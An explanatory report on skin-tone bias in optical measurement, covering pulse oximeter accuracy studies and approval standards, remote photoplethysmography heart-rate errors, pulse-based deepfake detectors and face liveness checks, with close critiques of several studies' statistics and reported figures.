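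Two later studies used instruments to measure skin colour and took oximeter readings at the same time as the blood samples. The first, EquiOx, covered 631 intensive-care patients in San Francisco, 14 percent of whom had dark skin. Readings were too low on average in every skin group, which seems to contradict the earlier work. The median error was −1.7 points, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment*.

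Pulse oximeter readings on dark skin were about half a point higher than on light skin after statistical adjustment, so they were closer to the true values on average. But a fifth of all readings were too high, which is dangerous because it can hide a shortage of oxygen. These high readings were more common in patients with dark skin, the study's first author, Carolyn Hendrickson, said in the American College of Cardiology's *EquiOx*.

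The second study, EXAKT, explains how both results can be true. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five fingertip models that England's National Health Service (NHS) had supplied to covid patients at home. They compared 11,018 readings with blood samples from 903 patients in 24 intensive-care units, and deliberately recruited more people with darker skin than a random sample would contain.

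All five models read too low when true saturation was high and too high when it was low. At any given saturation, they read 0.6 to 1.5 points higher on average on dark skin (an ITA of −44 degrees) than on light skin (46 degrees). The readings on dark skin were therefore closer to the true value when a patient had plenty of oxygen, but further from it when the patient had too little.

NHS advice told patients at home to seek help if their reading was 94 percent or below. Martin and colleagues therefore looked at patients whose true saturation was 92 percent or less and estimated how often each oximeter model read above 94, which would have wrongly reassured them. Depending on the model, this happened in 1.2 to 26.9 percent of cases for light skin and 7.6 to 62.2 percent for dark skin. But false alarms were less common on dark skin.

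These rates are better evidence of a device fault than the 2020 percentages because they cover only patients who were short of oxygen. Their main limitation is that they come from very ill patients, who often have poor circulation in their fingers, so the gap may be smaller among people using the same devices at home. Only 16 percent of the blood samples showed a saturation of 92 percent or less.

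Differences of a point or so can matter this much because oximeter errors vary a lot from one reading to the next. Benner and colleagues worked through an example using pooled results from earlier studies, in which readings averaged 1.16 points too high for Black patients and 0.44 points too high for White patients, with standard deviations of 4.48 and 3.80. With those figures, a Black patient with a reading of 94 percent has a 14 percent chance of a true saturation below 88 percent, compared with 7 percent for a White patient. The wider spread contributes about as much as the higher average, since either one alone would raise the risk from 7 percent to 10 or 11 percent.

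### Sleep apnoea

People with sleep apnoea repeatedly stop breathing, or breathe too little, during the night. Clinics often count an episode only if the oximeter reading falls by a set amount, commonly 4 percentage points. If the oximeter overestimates oxygen levels more as they fall, the drop looks smaller than it is. A fall from 96 to 92 percent might appear as 96 to 93, and the episode would not count.

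*Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes an analysis suggesting that this affects diagnosis. Ali Azarbarzin and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, used data from two long-running health studies. They identified breathing events from airflow alone, then checked how many also met the 4-point rule. The proportion was 21 percent lower in Black participants than in White participants in one study and 20 percent lower in the other. When the researchers scored events by the change in heart rate instead, they found no comparable gap.

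The two studies agree closely, and the heart-rate result makes it less likely that Black participants had milder events. But the comparison was by race and had no arterial blood samples to show the true fall in oxygen. Differences in weight or lung function could also affect how far oxygen falls when someone stops breathing.

It is less clear how much these errors harm patients. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a review of hospital studies, concludes that hidden low oxygen is probably more common in Black patients, but that there is too little evidence for firm conclusions about differences in outcomes.

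### Studies that found little or no difference

Nine of the 18 prospective clinical studies in the review *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation* found no inaccuracy related to skin tone. Some of these nine were unlikely to detect such an inaccuracy even if it existed. The largest enrolled 400 hospital patients in Australia and New Zealand, but only one had dark skin, so the researchers could compare only light and medium skin.

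Other negative results may be correct for the device tested. *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* combined nine studies of one device, with more than 10,000 data points. The only significant gap in average error between dark and light skin was 0.28 points, at saturations between 70 and 80 percent. The five models in EXAKT differed widely, so some oximeters could plausibly have almost no bias.

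*A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* describes an older study of 152 patients, 15 of them Black, in which one oximeter was more accurate for the Black patients. That oximeter read about 0.9 points too low on average, so slightly higher readings in Black patients would have been closer to the true values, as EXAKT found at high saturations.

*Masimo pulse oximetry found accurate across all skin tones* (Shryock, 2025) reports the first results of INSPIRE, a study of Masimo's oximeters in intensive care. So far, the researchers, at the Medical University of South Carolina, have found no meaningful difference between light and dark skin and no cases of hidden low oxygen. They measured skin colour with an instrument, and nearly 40 percent of the samples came from patients with weak blood flow, which makes this a fairly demanding test. But the results cover only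 50 of a planned 502 patients. If 6 percent of such patients had hidden low oxygen, a sample of 50 would still contain none about one time in 20.

Masimo itself announced the findings, and Shryock does not name the study's funder. Masimo also made one of the LED oximeters that performed poorly in the laser test, whose researchers worked for a would-be competitor. The full INSPIRE results should be more informative than either study.

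### How biased devices pass approval tests

Regulators have mostly judged oximeters by one number, the root mean square error (A_RMS), which combines the average error with the spread:

A_RMS = √(average error² + standard deviation²)

The usual limit for A_RMS is 3 points. Suppose an oximeter's errors have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and its readings are correct on average for light skin but 1.5 points too high on average for dark skin. Its A_RMS is 2.5 on light skin and 2.9 on dark skin, so it would pass even if the manufacturer tested each group separately. But if the errors follow a bell curve, a patient with a true saturation of 91 percent will get a reading above 94 about 12 percent of the time with light skin and 27 percent with dark skin.

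Martin and colleagues found much the same in real devices, where A_RMS showed no consistent pattern across skin tones even though the rates of missed low oxygen differed greatly. They also criticise the current international standard because it requires only 10 people and, by their reading, doesn't specify their skin tones. Pologe and colleagues read the rules as requiring at least two darkly pigmented people among the 10, but two are too few to reliably detect a one-point difference. A draft revision would raise the minimum to 24 people, with at least six from each end of the Monk scale.

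The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has recommended since 2013 that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones. Sleep Review reports that only a quarter of the FDA's clearance summaries for oximeters since 2016 contain any of 17 terms for race, ethnicity or skin colour. Some manufacturers may have run such tests without mentioning them in the summary, but buyers then have no way to know about them.

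In January 2025 the FDA proposed stricter recommendations in a draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). Manufacturers would test at least 150 people, take 20 to 24 pairs of measurements from each, and grade skin by both the Monk scale and ITA. They would have to meet a limit on A_RMS and also show that the average error varied little with skin tone.

The FDA has not finalised the draft. In October 2026 it listed doing so among its second-tier priorities for the fiscal year ending September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even the final version would be non-binding. It would also exclude oximeters sold for general wellness, which include many of those sold in pharmacies and online, as MedTech Dive reported when the draft came out.

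The proposed test may also be too lenient. It would accept a difference in average error of 1.5 points across 100 degrees of ITA. In EXAKT, the models' average error differed by 0.6 to 1.5 points across 90 degrees, so most could probably pass this part of the test even though they missed low oxygen at least twice as often on dark skin. Martin and colleagues suggest regulators may need stricter limits. Limiting the difference in missed cases at the readings doctors and patients act on would address the problem more directly.

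### What carries over to liveness checks

Pulse oximeters show that skin pigment can bias an optical device that has passed its approval tests. They also show that testers can miss the bias when they recruit few people with dark skin and judge the device on its overall error. Liveness vendors could make the same mistakes and report a low overall BPCER even if the rate is much higher for people with dark skin.

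The oximeter studies measured errors in blood oxygen readings, so they don't show that a camera will miss a pulse. An oximeter that reads 95 percent when the true figure is 90 has detected the pulse but converted the light signal to the wrong oxygen level. A liveness check that looks for a pulse doesn't need to estimate oxygen, so the threefold difference that Sjoding and colleagues found doesn't imply that such checks reject three times as many Black people. The studies are even less relevant to checks that classify a photo without looking for a pulse.

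Signal strength is a more relevant concern. In the first invented example, melanin left R unchanged but halved the red pulse from 10 units to 5. If the detector has constant noise of 2 units, the pulse falls from 5 times the noise to 2.5 times. Dividing by the steady part doesn't help, because it scales the noise and the pulse equally. Blaney and Fantini acknowledge that lasers don't solve this problem either.

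*Quantitative evaluation of skin pigmentation effects on photoplethysmography using vascular finger phantoms* provides some direct evidence for this weaker signal. In tests on artificial fingers, darker pigment reduced both the size of the pulse signal and its strength relative to noise. Artificial fingers let researchers change only the pigment, but they can't show how often a device would fail on real people.

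The closest evidence from patients is a study of 295 adults in a US emergency department. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation* counts it among the studies that found no inaccuracy. Oxygen readings were equally accurate across skin tones, but the oximeter more often had trouble getting a stable signal from patients with darker skin. Reporting only the accuracy of oxygen readings can hide this kind of failure, which is the one that matters for a liveness check. An oximeter presses against the finger and supplies its own light, whereas a phone usually has to find a pulse in light reflected from a face some distance away, so only tests on face video can show how often a phone fails to find one.

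## Finding a pulse in a face video

Remote photoplethysmography (rPPG) measures the same pulse as an oximeter, but from changes in the colour of the face that are too small for people to notice. It often needs only a phone camera and room light.

Most rPPG research is about measuring heart rate without touching the patient, and almost all the evidence on skin tone comes from that work. Liveness checks and deepfake detectors use the same signal to decide whether a video shows a real person. Larger heart-rate errors on dark skin are a reason to suspect more false rejections, but they don't show how many.

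### From video to heart rate

Software finds the face in each frame and selects areas of bare skin, usually the forehead and cheeks. It averages the red, green and blue values separately across those areas, which gives three numbers per frame. Averaging is essential because a heartbeat may change a pixel by less than one step on the camera's scale of 0 to 255, and random noise in a single pixel is usually larger than that. If the noise in each pixel is independent, averaging 10,000 pixels reduces it by a factor of 100.

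The three averages still contain much larger changes from head movement and lighting. CHROM, a standard method from 2013, removes many of these by combining the channels. In the version that Harraq (2026), in *Pulse or Provenance?*, describes, the software divides each channel by its own average over the clip, so that R, G and B all vary around 1. It then computes:

X = 3R − 2G

Y = 1.5R + G − 1.5B

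S = X − αY, where α = σ(X) / σ(Y)

Here σ is the standard deviation over the clip, and S is the pulse signal.

If the person leans towards a lamp and all three channels rise by 10 percent, X and Y both rise by 0.1. If changes like this dominate the clip, X and Y vary by the same amount, so α is about 1 and the subtraction cancels the lighting changes. A heartbeat affects the channels unequally, because blood absorbs more green light than red. If a heartbeat lowers R by 0.1 percent, G by 0.5 percent and B by 0.3 percent (invented figures), X rises by 0.007 and Y falls by 0.002, so S rises by 0.009. Only the heartbeat is left in S, even though the lamp changed the green channel 20 times as much. The method works less well when the lighting changes colour as well as brightness, as when a bright screen lights the face.

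Next, the software discards frequencies that can't be a heart rate. It usually keeps 0.7 to 4 Hz, which is 42 to 240 beats per minute. A Fourier transform then shows how strong each remaining frequency is, and the software reports the strongest as the heart rate, so a peak at 1.2 Hz becomes 72 beats per minute. Noise also has a strongest frequency, so this procedure gives a heart rate even for a video with no pulse in it.

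A longer clip makes a true pulse easier to tell from noise because it contains more beats. At a heart rate of 72 beats per minute, a five-second clip contains only six beats. Some newer methods, such as DeepPhys and PhysNet, are neural networks that learn most of these steps from videos of people whose heart rate is known.

### How the signal gets lost

Melanin weakens the pulse signal in a video because light passes through it twice, on the way to the blood and on the way back to the camera. Some light reflects off the surface of the skin and carries almost no pulse signal. Melanin doesn't reduce this reflected light, so it makes up a larger share of the light reaching the camera from darker skin.

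In the following invented example, brightness is on the camera's scale of 0 to 255, and each heartbeat changes the light returning from inside the skin by 0.5 percent.

| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Light reflected from the surface | 10 | 10 |
| Light returning from inside the skin | 150 | 30 |
| Change with each heartbeat | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Noise left after averaging | 0.05 | 0.05 |
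| Pulse divided by noise | 15 | 3 |
| Pulse divided by noise in half the light | 7.5 | 1.5 |

As with an oximeter, dividing by the average brightness doesn't help. The example simplifies the noise, part of which comes from the random arrival of photons. That part falls as the picture gets darker, but only with the square root of the brightness, so the pulse signal still shrinks faster.

Dim light has the same effect as melanin, and the two effects multiply. A phone can brighten a dark picture by amplifying it, but this amplifies the noise too. It can also collect light for longer, but at 30 frames per second each exposure can last at most a thirtieth of a second. Cheaper cameras tend to have smaller sensors, which collect less light.

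Compression removes more of the pulse, because it shrinks video files by discarding small changes between frames that viewers wouldn't miss, including those caused by a pulse. Very light skin can also cause a problem in strong light, because pixels that reach the camera's maximum value can't register further change.

### Heart-rate errors by skin tone

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Skin Tone and Gender*, Nowara, McDuff and Veeraraghavan (2020) combined three datasets with 73 people and more than 400 videos. Their main finding was a marked drop in rPPG accuracy on the darkest skin. The drop was larger for some methods than others, and under some conditions rPPG worked on every skin type. The sample is small for this comparison. An even split across the six Fitzpatrick skin types would give about 12 people per type, so a few difficult videos could account for much of the drop.

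A sudden drop at the dark end of the scale makes sense physically. The software reads even a weak pulse correctly as long as it is the strongest frequency. Once noise produces a stronger peak, the reading can be wrong by any amount. The average error for a group may therefore combine many good readings with a few that are very wrong.

*Diverse R-PPG* (2020) reports a similar pattern in another dataset. A basic method had an average error of 3.94 beats per minute on light skin, 4.14 on medium skin and 6.20 on dark skin. A variant that weighted the signal by its quality reduced the error on light skin by 0.08 but increased it on dark skin by 1.04. An engineer who tested this variant only on light-skinned volunteers would have concluded that it was slightly better.

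The size of the drop in Nowara's study is harder to establish. *Demographic bias in public remote photoplethysmography datasets* (Bondarenko, Menon and Elgendi, 2025) gives the study's average error as 4.23 beats per minute for Fitzpatrick types I to V and 13.58 for type VI. These second-hand figures need some caution because the same article misreports another study. It reports that *Evaluation of biases in remote photoplethysmography methods* (Dasari, Prakash and colleagues, 2021) found errors of 5.2 beats per minute on lighter skin and 14.1 on darker skin for traditional methods, but those numbers don't appear in that paper, which reported no significant difference between its two groups.

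Dasari's team at Carnegie Mellon University used a Samsung J7 phone to film 140 people in India and Sierra Leone for at least two minutes each, in ordinary indoor surroundings. They compared five rPPG methods with a finger oximeter, using the 44 people from India and a random 44 of the 96 from Sierra Leone. Skin colour in the videos differed clearly between the countries, but no method gave significantly different pulse rates for the two groups. The team concluded that rPPG works well on people the usual datasets leave out, as long as there isn't too much movement or disturbance.

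The statistical test is too weak to support that conclusion because it compared the pulse rates in the two countries, not the software's errors. If the software had shuffled the readings from Sierra Leone so that nearly everyone there got somebody else's pulse rate, the overall spread of pulse rates would have been the same, and the test would still have found no difference.

The paper's average error of about 1 beat per minute is not reassuring either, because it averages five methods whose errors partly cancel out. One was off by 14.9 beats per minute on average, and another by 14.1 in the opposite direction. Errors also varied widely between videos, with a standard deviation of about 11 beats per minute, compared with 3 or 4 in the studies that introduced these methods.

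The researchers removed the nine worst videos from the data, and these included a larger share of the videos from Sierra Leone than of those from India, so the main test may have missed something. All nine had rapid movement, poor or changing light, or a second person in view, so we can't tell from them whether skin tone contributed. But people take selfies in similar conditions, and a bank can't exclude customers whose videos are hard to analyze.

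Most other studies could hardly have detected a gap, because they included so few people with dark skin. Bondarenko and colleagues reviewed 100 studies that used public datasets. The most popular, UBFC-rPPG, has 42 participants and appeared in 26 percent of the studies. PURE, with 10 participants, appeared in 17 percent, and COHFACE, with 40, in 11 percent. Participants in all three are mainly White. BP4D+, which has 140 participants and includes Black, Hispanic and Asian people, appeared in fewer than 5 percent.

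The audit describes who was filmed but does not measure how large the errors were. It also inferred skin tone from ethnicity labels, and its "Black & Latino" group covers seven of the ten Monk shades. As a check, two of the researchers graded the skin of people in PURE by eye and never differed by more than one shade. But one of them gave everybody the same grade, so the agreement mostly reflects how similar the participants looked. The labels alone still show that dark-skinned participants were scarce, though not their exact proportions.

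### Radar, better software and synthetic faces

Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) combined a camera with radar, which detects the small movements of the chest with each heartbeat and doesn't depend on skin colour. *CardiacMamba* (2025) compares several methods by the difference between their average errors on light and dark skin. The difference was 4.97 beats per minute for CHROM, 2.22 for the neural network PhysNet, 0.67 for the UCLA combination and 0.26 for the paper's own combination of camera and radar. Researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so the ranking of the two combinations is less certain than their advantage over a camera alone.

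*Contrast-Phys+* (2023) supports that advantage with tests on EquiPleth, the UCLA team's dataset. Radar alone had the smallest gap between skin tones, followed by radar with a camera. That order makes sense because adding a camera brings back some dependence on skin colour. Among the camera-only methods, the paper's own had a smaller gap than PhysNet, so better software can help without new hardware.

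Radar is of little use for most selfie checks because few phones have a suitable sensor. Software is easier to change. The method in *Diverse R-PPG* reduced errors for every skin tone, especially dark skin, but it still worked best on light skin.

Engineers can also train neural networks on synthetic faces, either by generating new faces with a known pulse or by darkening the skin in existing videos while keeping the pulse. This avoids filming hundreds of extra volunteers with medical sensors attached. Bondarenko and colleagues cite one study of such skin-tone transfer as promising but don't say how much it reduced the gap. A network can learn from synthetic faces what a weak pulse looks like, but it can't recover a pulse that the camera failed to record. Synthetic faces may also be too easy, because a darkened copy of a bright, clean video won't contain the noise in real video of a dark-skinned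 person in a dim room unless the engineers add it.

### From a pulse to a verdict

Engineers first used rPPG for face liveness detection in 2016. According to *A Survey on Anti-Spoofing Methods for Facial Recognition with RGB Cameras*, it easily catches photos, which have no pulse, and most masks, which hide the skin underneath. But it catches only poor-quality video replays, because a good recording of a real face also contains the colour changes from that person's heartbeat.

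A simple check could measure the ratio of the strongest frequency's strength to the noise and accept anyone above a threshold. With a threshold of 2 in the invented example above, both people pass in normal light, with ratios of 15 and 3. In half the light, the ratios fall to 7.5 and 1.5, and the check rejects only the person with darker skin.

An average error in beats per minute doesn't convert into a rejection rate. Suppose the software misreads everyone in one group by 4 beats per minute but always finds a clear pulse. In another group of 100, it reads 90 people perfectly but loses the signal of the other 10 and misreads them by 40. The average error is 4 in both groups, but a liveness check would reject nobody from the first and 10 percent of the second. A method that reads everyone 14 beats too high may still detect a pulse in every live person. Predicting rejections requires knowing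 how often each group's signal falls below the detector's threshold, which heart-rate studies rarely report.

Real detectors are usually more complicated. *FakeCatcher* (Ciftci, Demir and Yin, 2019) describes a deepfake detector that looks for a pulse that is consistent across the face. One version divides the middle of the face into 32 areas and extracts a CHROM signal from each over a segment of 128 frames, or about four seconds. It arranges these signals and their frequencies into an image, and a neural network trained on real and fake videos estimates how likely the segment is to be real. The detector then combines the results from all of a video's segments into one verdict. It doesn't directly apply a threshold to pulse strength, but noise can still make the areas of a real face look inconsistent.

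FakeCatcher wrongly labeled 23.6 percent of the real videos in Celeb-DF, a collection of celebrity videos and deepfakes, as fake, and 14.7 percent of those in the team's own collection of online videos. Its overall accuracy on Celeb-DF was still 91.5 percent because the test contained a large number of fakes and it caught 99.4 percent of them. Ciftci and colleagues attribute the false alarms to head movement, lighting and other disturbances of the pulse signal. They argue that operators would rather have false alarms than missed fakes, as long as human reviewers can handle the extra work. That may be reasonable for a newsroom checking a few clips, but at a bank each false alarm means that a real customer has to wait or is turned away.

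Intel's version also produced false alarms in a small trial. A reporter tested it on about a dozen clips of Donald Trump and Joe Biden, according to the BBC's *Intel's deepfake detector tested on real and fake videos*. The system made only one mistake on the fakes but called several real clips fake. Pixelated video made blood flow harder to detect. Both men are White, so the trial did not test whether accuracy varies with skin tone.

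A search found no test that reports how often pulse-based liveness checks or deepfake detectors wrongly reject people of different skin tones. The closest evidence is a statement by Intel, which sells the deepfake detector FakeCatcher and employed one of its designers. Intel said it had tested the system on people of different genders and races and found no significant difference between skin colours, according to TechTarget's *Intel deepfake detector raises questions*. It gave no error rates or sample size, and with a small enough sample, even a large difference would not be statistically significant.

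Some other deepfake detectors do make more false alarms on dark skin. Dinki (2024) reported that Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, made a collage of hundreds of faces that his own detection algorithms had wrongly called fake, and most had darker skin. Existing detectors also often had a higher false alarm rate for Black men than for White women. But nothing in the report suggests that these detectors looked for a pulse, and the choice of training images could have caused the disparity.

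### Detectors that mostly ignore the pulse

The skin-tone evidence from heart-rate studies is relevant only if pulse-based detectors really use the pulse. Harraq's experiments suggest that many don't. The experiments focus on talking-face fakes, in which software animates a single photograph to match a voice. These should be the easiest fakes for a pulse check to catch, since there is no original video to copy a heartbeat from.

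Harraq measured performance with the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real video. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A simple classifier using CHROM signals scored 0.998. RhythmFormer, a neural network built to extract the pulse more accurately, led to a score of only 0.869. If the fakes were being detected by their missing heartbeat, RhythmFormer should have led to the higher score.

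The CHROM classifier did just as well when Harraq gave it the background instead of the face. Its most useful frequencies were between 4 and 12 Hz, or 240 to 720 cycles per minute, which is too fast for a heartbeat. When Harraq added an artificial pulse to the fakes, the share that passed as real rose only from 2.0 to 2.5 percent. But adding rapid colour flicker to real videos made the classifier label 99.8 percent of them fake. Harraq hypothesises that animation software makes small colour errors that vary from frame to frame, making the picture flicker.

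FakeCatcher's original tests showed an earlier sign of the same problem. The team used different frequency ranges to identify the real video in pairs of one real and one fake. They were right for 94.9 percent of pairs using frequencies above 4.68 Hz, or about 281 cycles per minute, but for only 88.5 percent using a range typical of heart rates.

Researchers can easily miss this problem because, as *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues* (2026) points out, many popular deepfake datasets don't include a separate recording of each person's pulse. Without one, nobody can check whether the signal a detector extracts comes from a heartbeat. *PulseGuard* (2026) cites a reported AUC of 0.999 on face swaps for the detector DeepFakesON-Phys. In Harraq's test on talking-face fakes, the same detector scored 0.575, only slightly better than guessing.

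The most worrying result for honest users comes from Harraq, who trained a CHROM classifier on one collection of real videos and talking-face fakes. The classifier labeled 99.1 percent of real videos from another collection as fake, compared with only 1 percent of real YouTube videos that had gone through the same collection process as the training videos. It seems to have learned to recognize how the real videos in its training set were collected and processed.

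A commercial liveness check with the same weakness might reject people because of their phone model or a change in the app's video compression. Skin tone could matter less than the heart-rate studies suggest, or matter for reasons unrelated to blood. The test would then have to include many phones as well as many skin tones.

It isn't clear how far these results apply to commercial checks. Harraq built most of the detectors from published designs, and the test set had only about 100 real videos of nine celebrities. Not every detector ignored the pulse. Removing the heart-rate frequencies from real videos made RhythmFormer's classifier classify 13.7 percent of them as fake, compared with 5.1 and 1.4 percent when Harraq removed other ranges of the same width. A detector like that could well reject more people whose pulse is hard to see. This type was also the least accurate of the four tested.

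### Deepfakes with a real heartbeat

A face swap starts with video of a real person, often called the driver, and replaces the face in each frame. Researchers showed in 2025 that the fake can keep the driver's pulse, as Harraq notes. They filmed 12 people in a studio, recorded the true pulse of some of them with medical sensors, and made more than 800 face swaps from the videos. Heart rates measured from the fakes differed from the driver's true rate by about 2 or 3 beats per minute on average, depending on the software, compared with 1.8 for the original videos.

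One of the programs they used, DeepFaceLive, works in real time, so the pulse in a live injection attack would be the attacker's own. An injected recording of the victim would contain the victim's pulse.

The pulse was a little weaker relative to the noise in the fakes, averaging about 46 percent of the noise power, compared with 64 percent in the original videos. An operator who set a threshold between these averages would reject many real people. The original videos were also recorded with an industrial camera under even white lighting, so a live person using a phone in a dim kitchen would often give a weaker signal than these fakes did. The people most at risk of wrongful rejection would be those whose pulse is hardest to record, probably including many with dark skin and cheap phones.

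The same researchers suggest examining how blood flow varies across the face, since a fake may reproduce the overall pulse but not the detailed pattern. Their first such detector had an AUC of 0.874, which is promising but far from good enough for a bank. The method needs a usable signal from much smaller areas of skin, and averaging over one thirty-second of the pixels leaves nearly six times as much noise. It might catch more face swaps, but it would need better light and a better camera than a check for a single pulse across the whole face.

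## Judging liveness from a photo or short clip

Many passive liveness checks take one photo or a few seconds of video and look for traces of paper, a screen or a mask rather than a pulse. A camera can record these traces more easily than a heartbeat. But the software learns from examples what a live face looks like, so its errors depend partly on whose faces are in the examples.

### Traces of a fake

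A camera records a printed or replayed face twice, once for the original picture and again during the check, and each step changes the image. *Cross-ethnicity Face Anti-spoofing Recognition Challenge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2020) lists lost skin detail, distorted colours, unnatural motion, a deformed shape and moiré patterns among the signs of a fake. Moiré patterns are wavy bands that appear when a screen's pixel grid doesn't line up with the camera's sensor grid. Screens also reflect light differently from skin, and *CASIA-SURF CeFA* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) notes bright speckles from these reflections in replayed video.

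Older software measures texture with a fixed formula. *Fairness-Aware Face Presentation Attack Detection Using Local Binary Patterns* (Ndibwile, Landon and Tuyisenge, 2026) uses one called local binary patterns (LBP). For each pixel, the software writes 1 for every neighbour that is at least as bright and 0 for every darker one. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 and its eight neighbours, going clockwise, have 104, 107, 103, 98, 95, 92, 97 and 101. The code is 11100001, which indicates a smooth edge because all the ones are next to each other around the pixel. Print dots can produce jumbled codes such as 10110010.

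The software does this at three distances from each pixel, divides the face into 64 blocks and counts the kinds of code in each block. That gives 3,456 numbers per picture. Training assigns a weight to each number, and the score is a weighted sum plus a constant:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₄₅₆x₃₄₅₆ + b

Neural networks learn their own features from the training pictures. Some engineers guide them, for example by training a network to estimate the depth of each part of the face, since paper and screens are flat. Without guidance, a network may learn any difference that happens to separate the live pictures from the fakes. Liu and colleagues warn that it could learn to recognise the edge of a screen, which would be useless once an attacker hid the edge. In the dataset they used, the live faces were all filmed indoors and some of the fakes outdoors. A network trained on it could learn that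 daylight means a fake and reject a real person who takes a selfie in the street.

### Why an unfamiliar face can look fake

Some detectors are trained only on pictures of live faces. Abduh and Ivrissimtzis (2022), in *Race Bias Analysis of Bona Fide Errors in Face Anti-Spoofing*, trained a network to compress these pictures and then rebuild them. The network rebuilds familiar kinds of picture well, so the check treats a large error as a sign of a fake. This can catch a kind of mask that no engineer had thought of. But the network may also rebuild a real face badly if it differs from the training faces, and the check can't distinguish that error from one caused by a fake.

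A detector trained on both live faces and fakes has a similar problem. It learns a boundary between the two, and an unfamiliar face can fall on either side. Suppose live faces in the training set have a skin contrast of 40 to 60 and printed ones have less than 30. If live faces from a group missing from the training set range from 25 to 45, the detector will classify some of them as fake. Adding pictures of that group to the training set would help, as long as its fakes have lower contrast than its live faces.

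Liveness checks can make errors on dark skin even when the training set includes many pictures of it, because the camera may not record enough detail. Cameras round brightness to whole numbers, which can change the LBP code. Without rounding, dividing every brightness value by five would leave the code the same, because the same pixels would still be brighter. With rounding, the pixel of 100 becomes 20, and its neighbour of 98 becomes 19.6, which rounds to 20. The two are now equal, so the code changes from 11100001 to 11110001. Random noise changes more of the code. Better light or a longer exposure would help more than extra training pictures.

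### Groups that were rare in training

Abduh and Ivrissimtzis trained one version of their detector on Replay-Attack, a dataset of 50 people, one of whom was African. They trained another on SiW, which has 165 people, about 12 of them African American. They tested both versions on SiW pictures, with 200 live faces and 200 fakes for each of four groups.

African faces had the fewest errors, though they should have had the most if rarity in training decided the result. Their two error rates averaged 13.5 percent with the first version and 11.5 percent with the second, compared with 26.0 and 21.0 percent for white faces.

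Averages like this are a poor guide to false rejections, however. The survey *Face Presentation Attack Detection* lists one method with a BPCER of 12.5 percent and an APCER of 1.3 percent, and another, from a different test on the same dataset, with a BPCER of 0.6 percent and an APCER of 11.4 percent. Their averages are close, at 6.9 and 6.0 percent, but the first method rejected real people about 20 times as often.

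Abduh and Ivrissimtzis therefore looked at the live faces separately. The version trained on Replay-Attack made fairly ordinary errors on average when rebuilding African faces, but the errors varied more than in any other group, and a few were very large. Even at thresholds lenient enough to accept almost everyone else, the check rejected the faces with those very large errors, so African faces fared worst at these thresholds. A test at a stricter threshold could miss this problem or even show the opposite.

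The 200 live pictures in the African group show only about a dozen people, so one person filmed in poor light could account for many of the large errors. The study's significance tests treat the pictures as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

A second test used 200 photos per group from a face-recognition dataset. The version trained on Replay-Attack, which is 76 percent white, rebuilt white faces best. The version trained on SiW rebuilt African faces best, even though they were the smallest group in its training set. The training data affected which group was most at risk, but a group's share of the data didn't predict how well it would do. At thresholds that rejected 1 or 2 percent of the photos, no difference between groups was statistically significant, but with only about two to four rejections per group, the test could have missed real differences.

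### CeFA and the unseen group

Most of the other evidence on ethnicity comes from a dataset called CeFA. Liu, Tan and colleagues released it in 2020 as the first face liveness dataset with explicit ethnic labels. It contains recordings of 500 African, 500 Central Asian and 500 East Asian people, plus another 107 subjects for mask attacks. Each of the 1,500 has one live recording, two of a printed photo and one of a replayed video. The camera recorded colour, depth and infrared at the same time.

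In a contest using CeFA, teams trained their software on one ethnicity and tested it on the other two. The 11 teams that used only colour video had average BPCERs (the share of live faces wrongly rejected) ranging from 0.7 to 29.0 percent. The team with the lowest rate accepted more than half of the fakes, while the winner rejected 5.3 percent of live faces and accepted 0.1 percent of fakes. Many of the live faces the winner rejected had moved a lot. But the test included no new faces from the ethnicity used in training, so it can't show how much of the error came from unfamiliar ethnicity.

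Infrared may reduce the problem. In Liu and colleagues' cross-ethnicity tests for the dataset paper, a network using colour alone rejected 10.3 percent of live faces. Adding depth reduced this to 9.2 percent, and adding infrared as well brought it to 2.2 percent. They attribute the improvement to skin colour varying less under infrared, though a third type of image could help with any face. Ordinary phone selfies contain only colour, without depth or infrared data.

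Ntung, Tuyisenge and Ndibwile (2026), in *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection*, compared three neural networks on CeFA. They trained each on African and East Asian faces and left out Central Asian faces entirely. ResNet18 is a convolutional network, a type that builds up a picture from small local patterns. DeiT-S and ViT-Tiny are transformers, which compare patches across the whole picture. ResNet18 and DeiT-S had already learned from a large collection of general images, while ViT-Tiny started from nothing. These are the BPCERs they reported:

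| Network | African, in training | East Asian, in training | Central Asian, not in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.38% | 0.18% | 10.44% |
| DeiT-S | 0.73% | 0.47% | 2.89% |
| ViT-Tiny | 1.45% | 0.81% | 2.04% |

At first sight, absence from the training data mattered far more than dark skin. African faces had somewhat higher rates than East Asian ones, but the group left out of training had the highest rate with every network. Ntung and colleagues conclude that transformers perform better on unfamiliar groups.

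The figures may not be false rejection rates, though, because the team seems to have counted printed and replayed faces as live people. The 10.44 percent comes from 3,131 rejections among 30,000 Central Asian images that the team counted as live. But Ndibwile and colleagues, an overlapping team using the same dataset, give 30,000 as the total number of Central Asian images, and both papers say that only one recording in four is live. The remaining images in the June test were 1,793 fakes, apparently all silicone masks.

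If so, only about 7,500 of the 30,000 images were live, and the 3,131 rejections were an unknown mix of real people and fakes the network caught correctly. ResNet18's true rate of rejecting real people could be anywhere from 0 to 42 percent, and DeiT-S's from 0 to 12 percent. The image totals for the other two groups suggest the same mistake. The team may instead have taken extra frames from the live videos without saying so. Until somebody recounts the images, the 10.44 percent isn't a reliable estimate of how often such checks reject real people.

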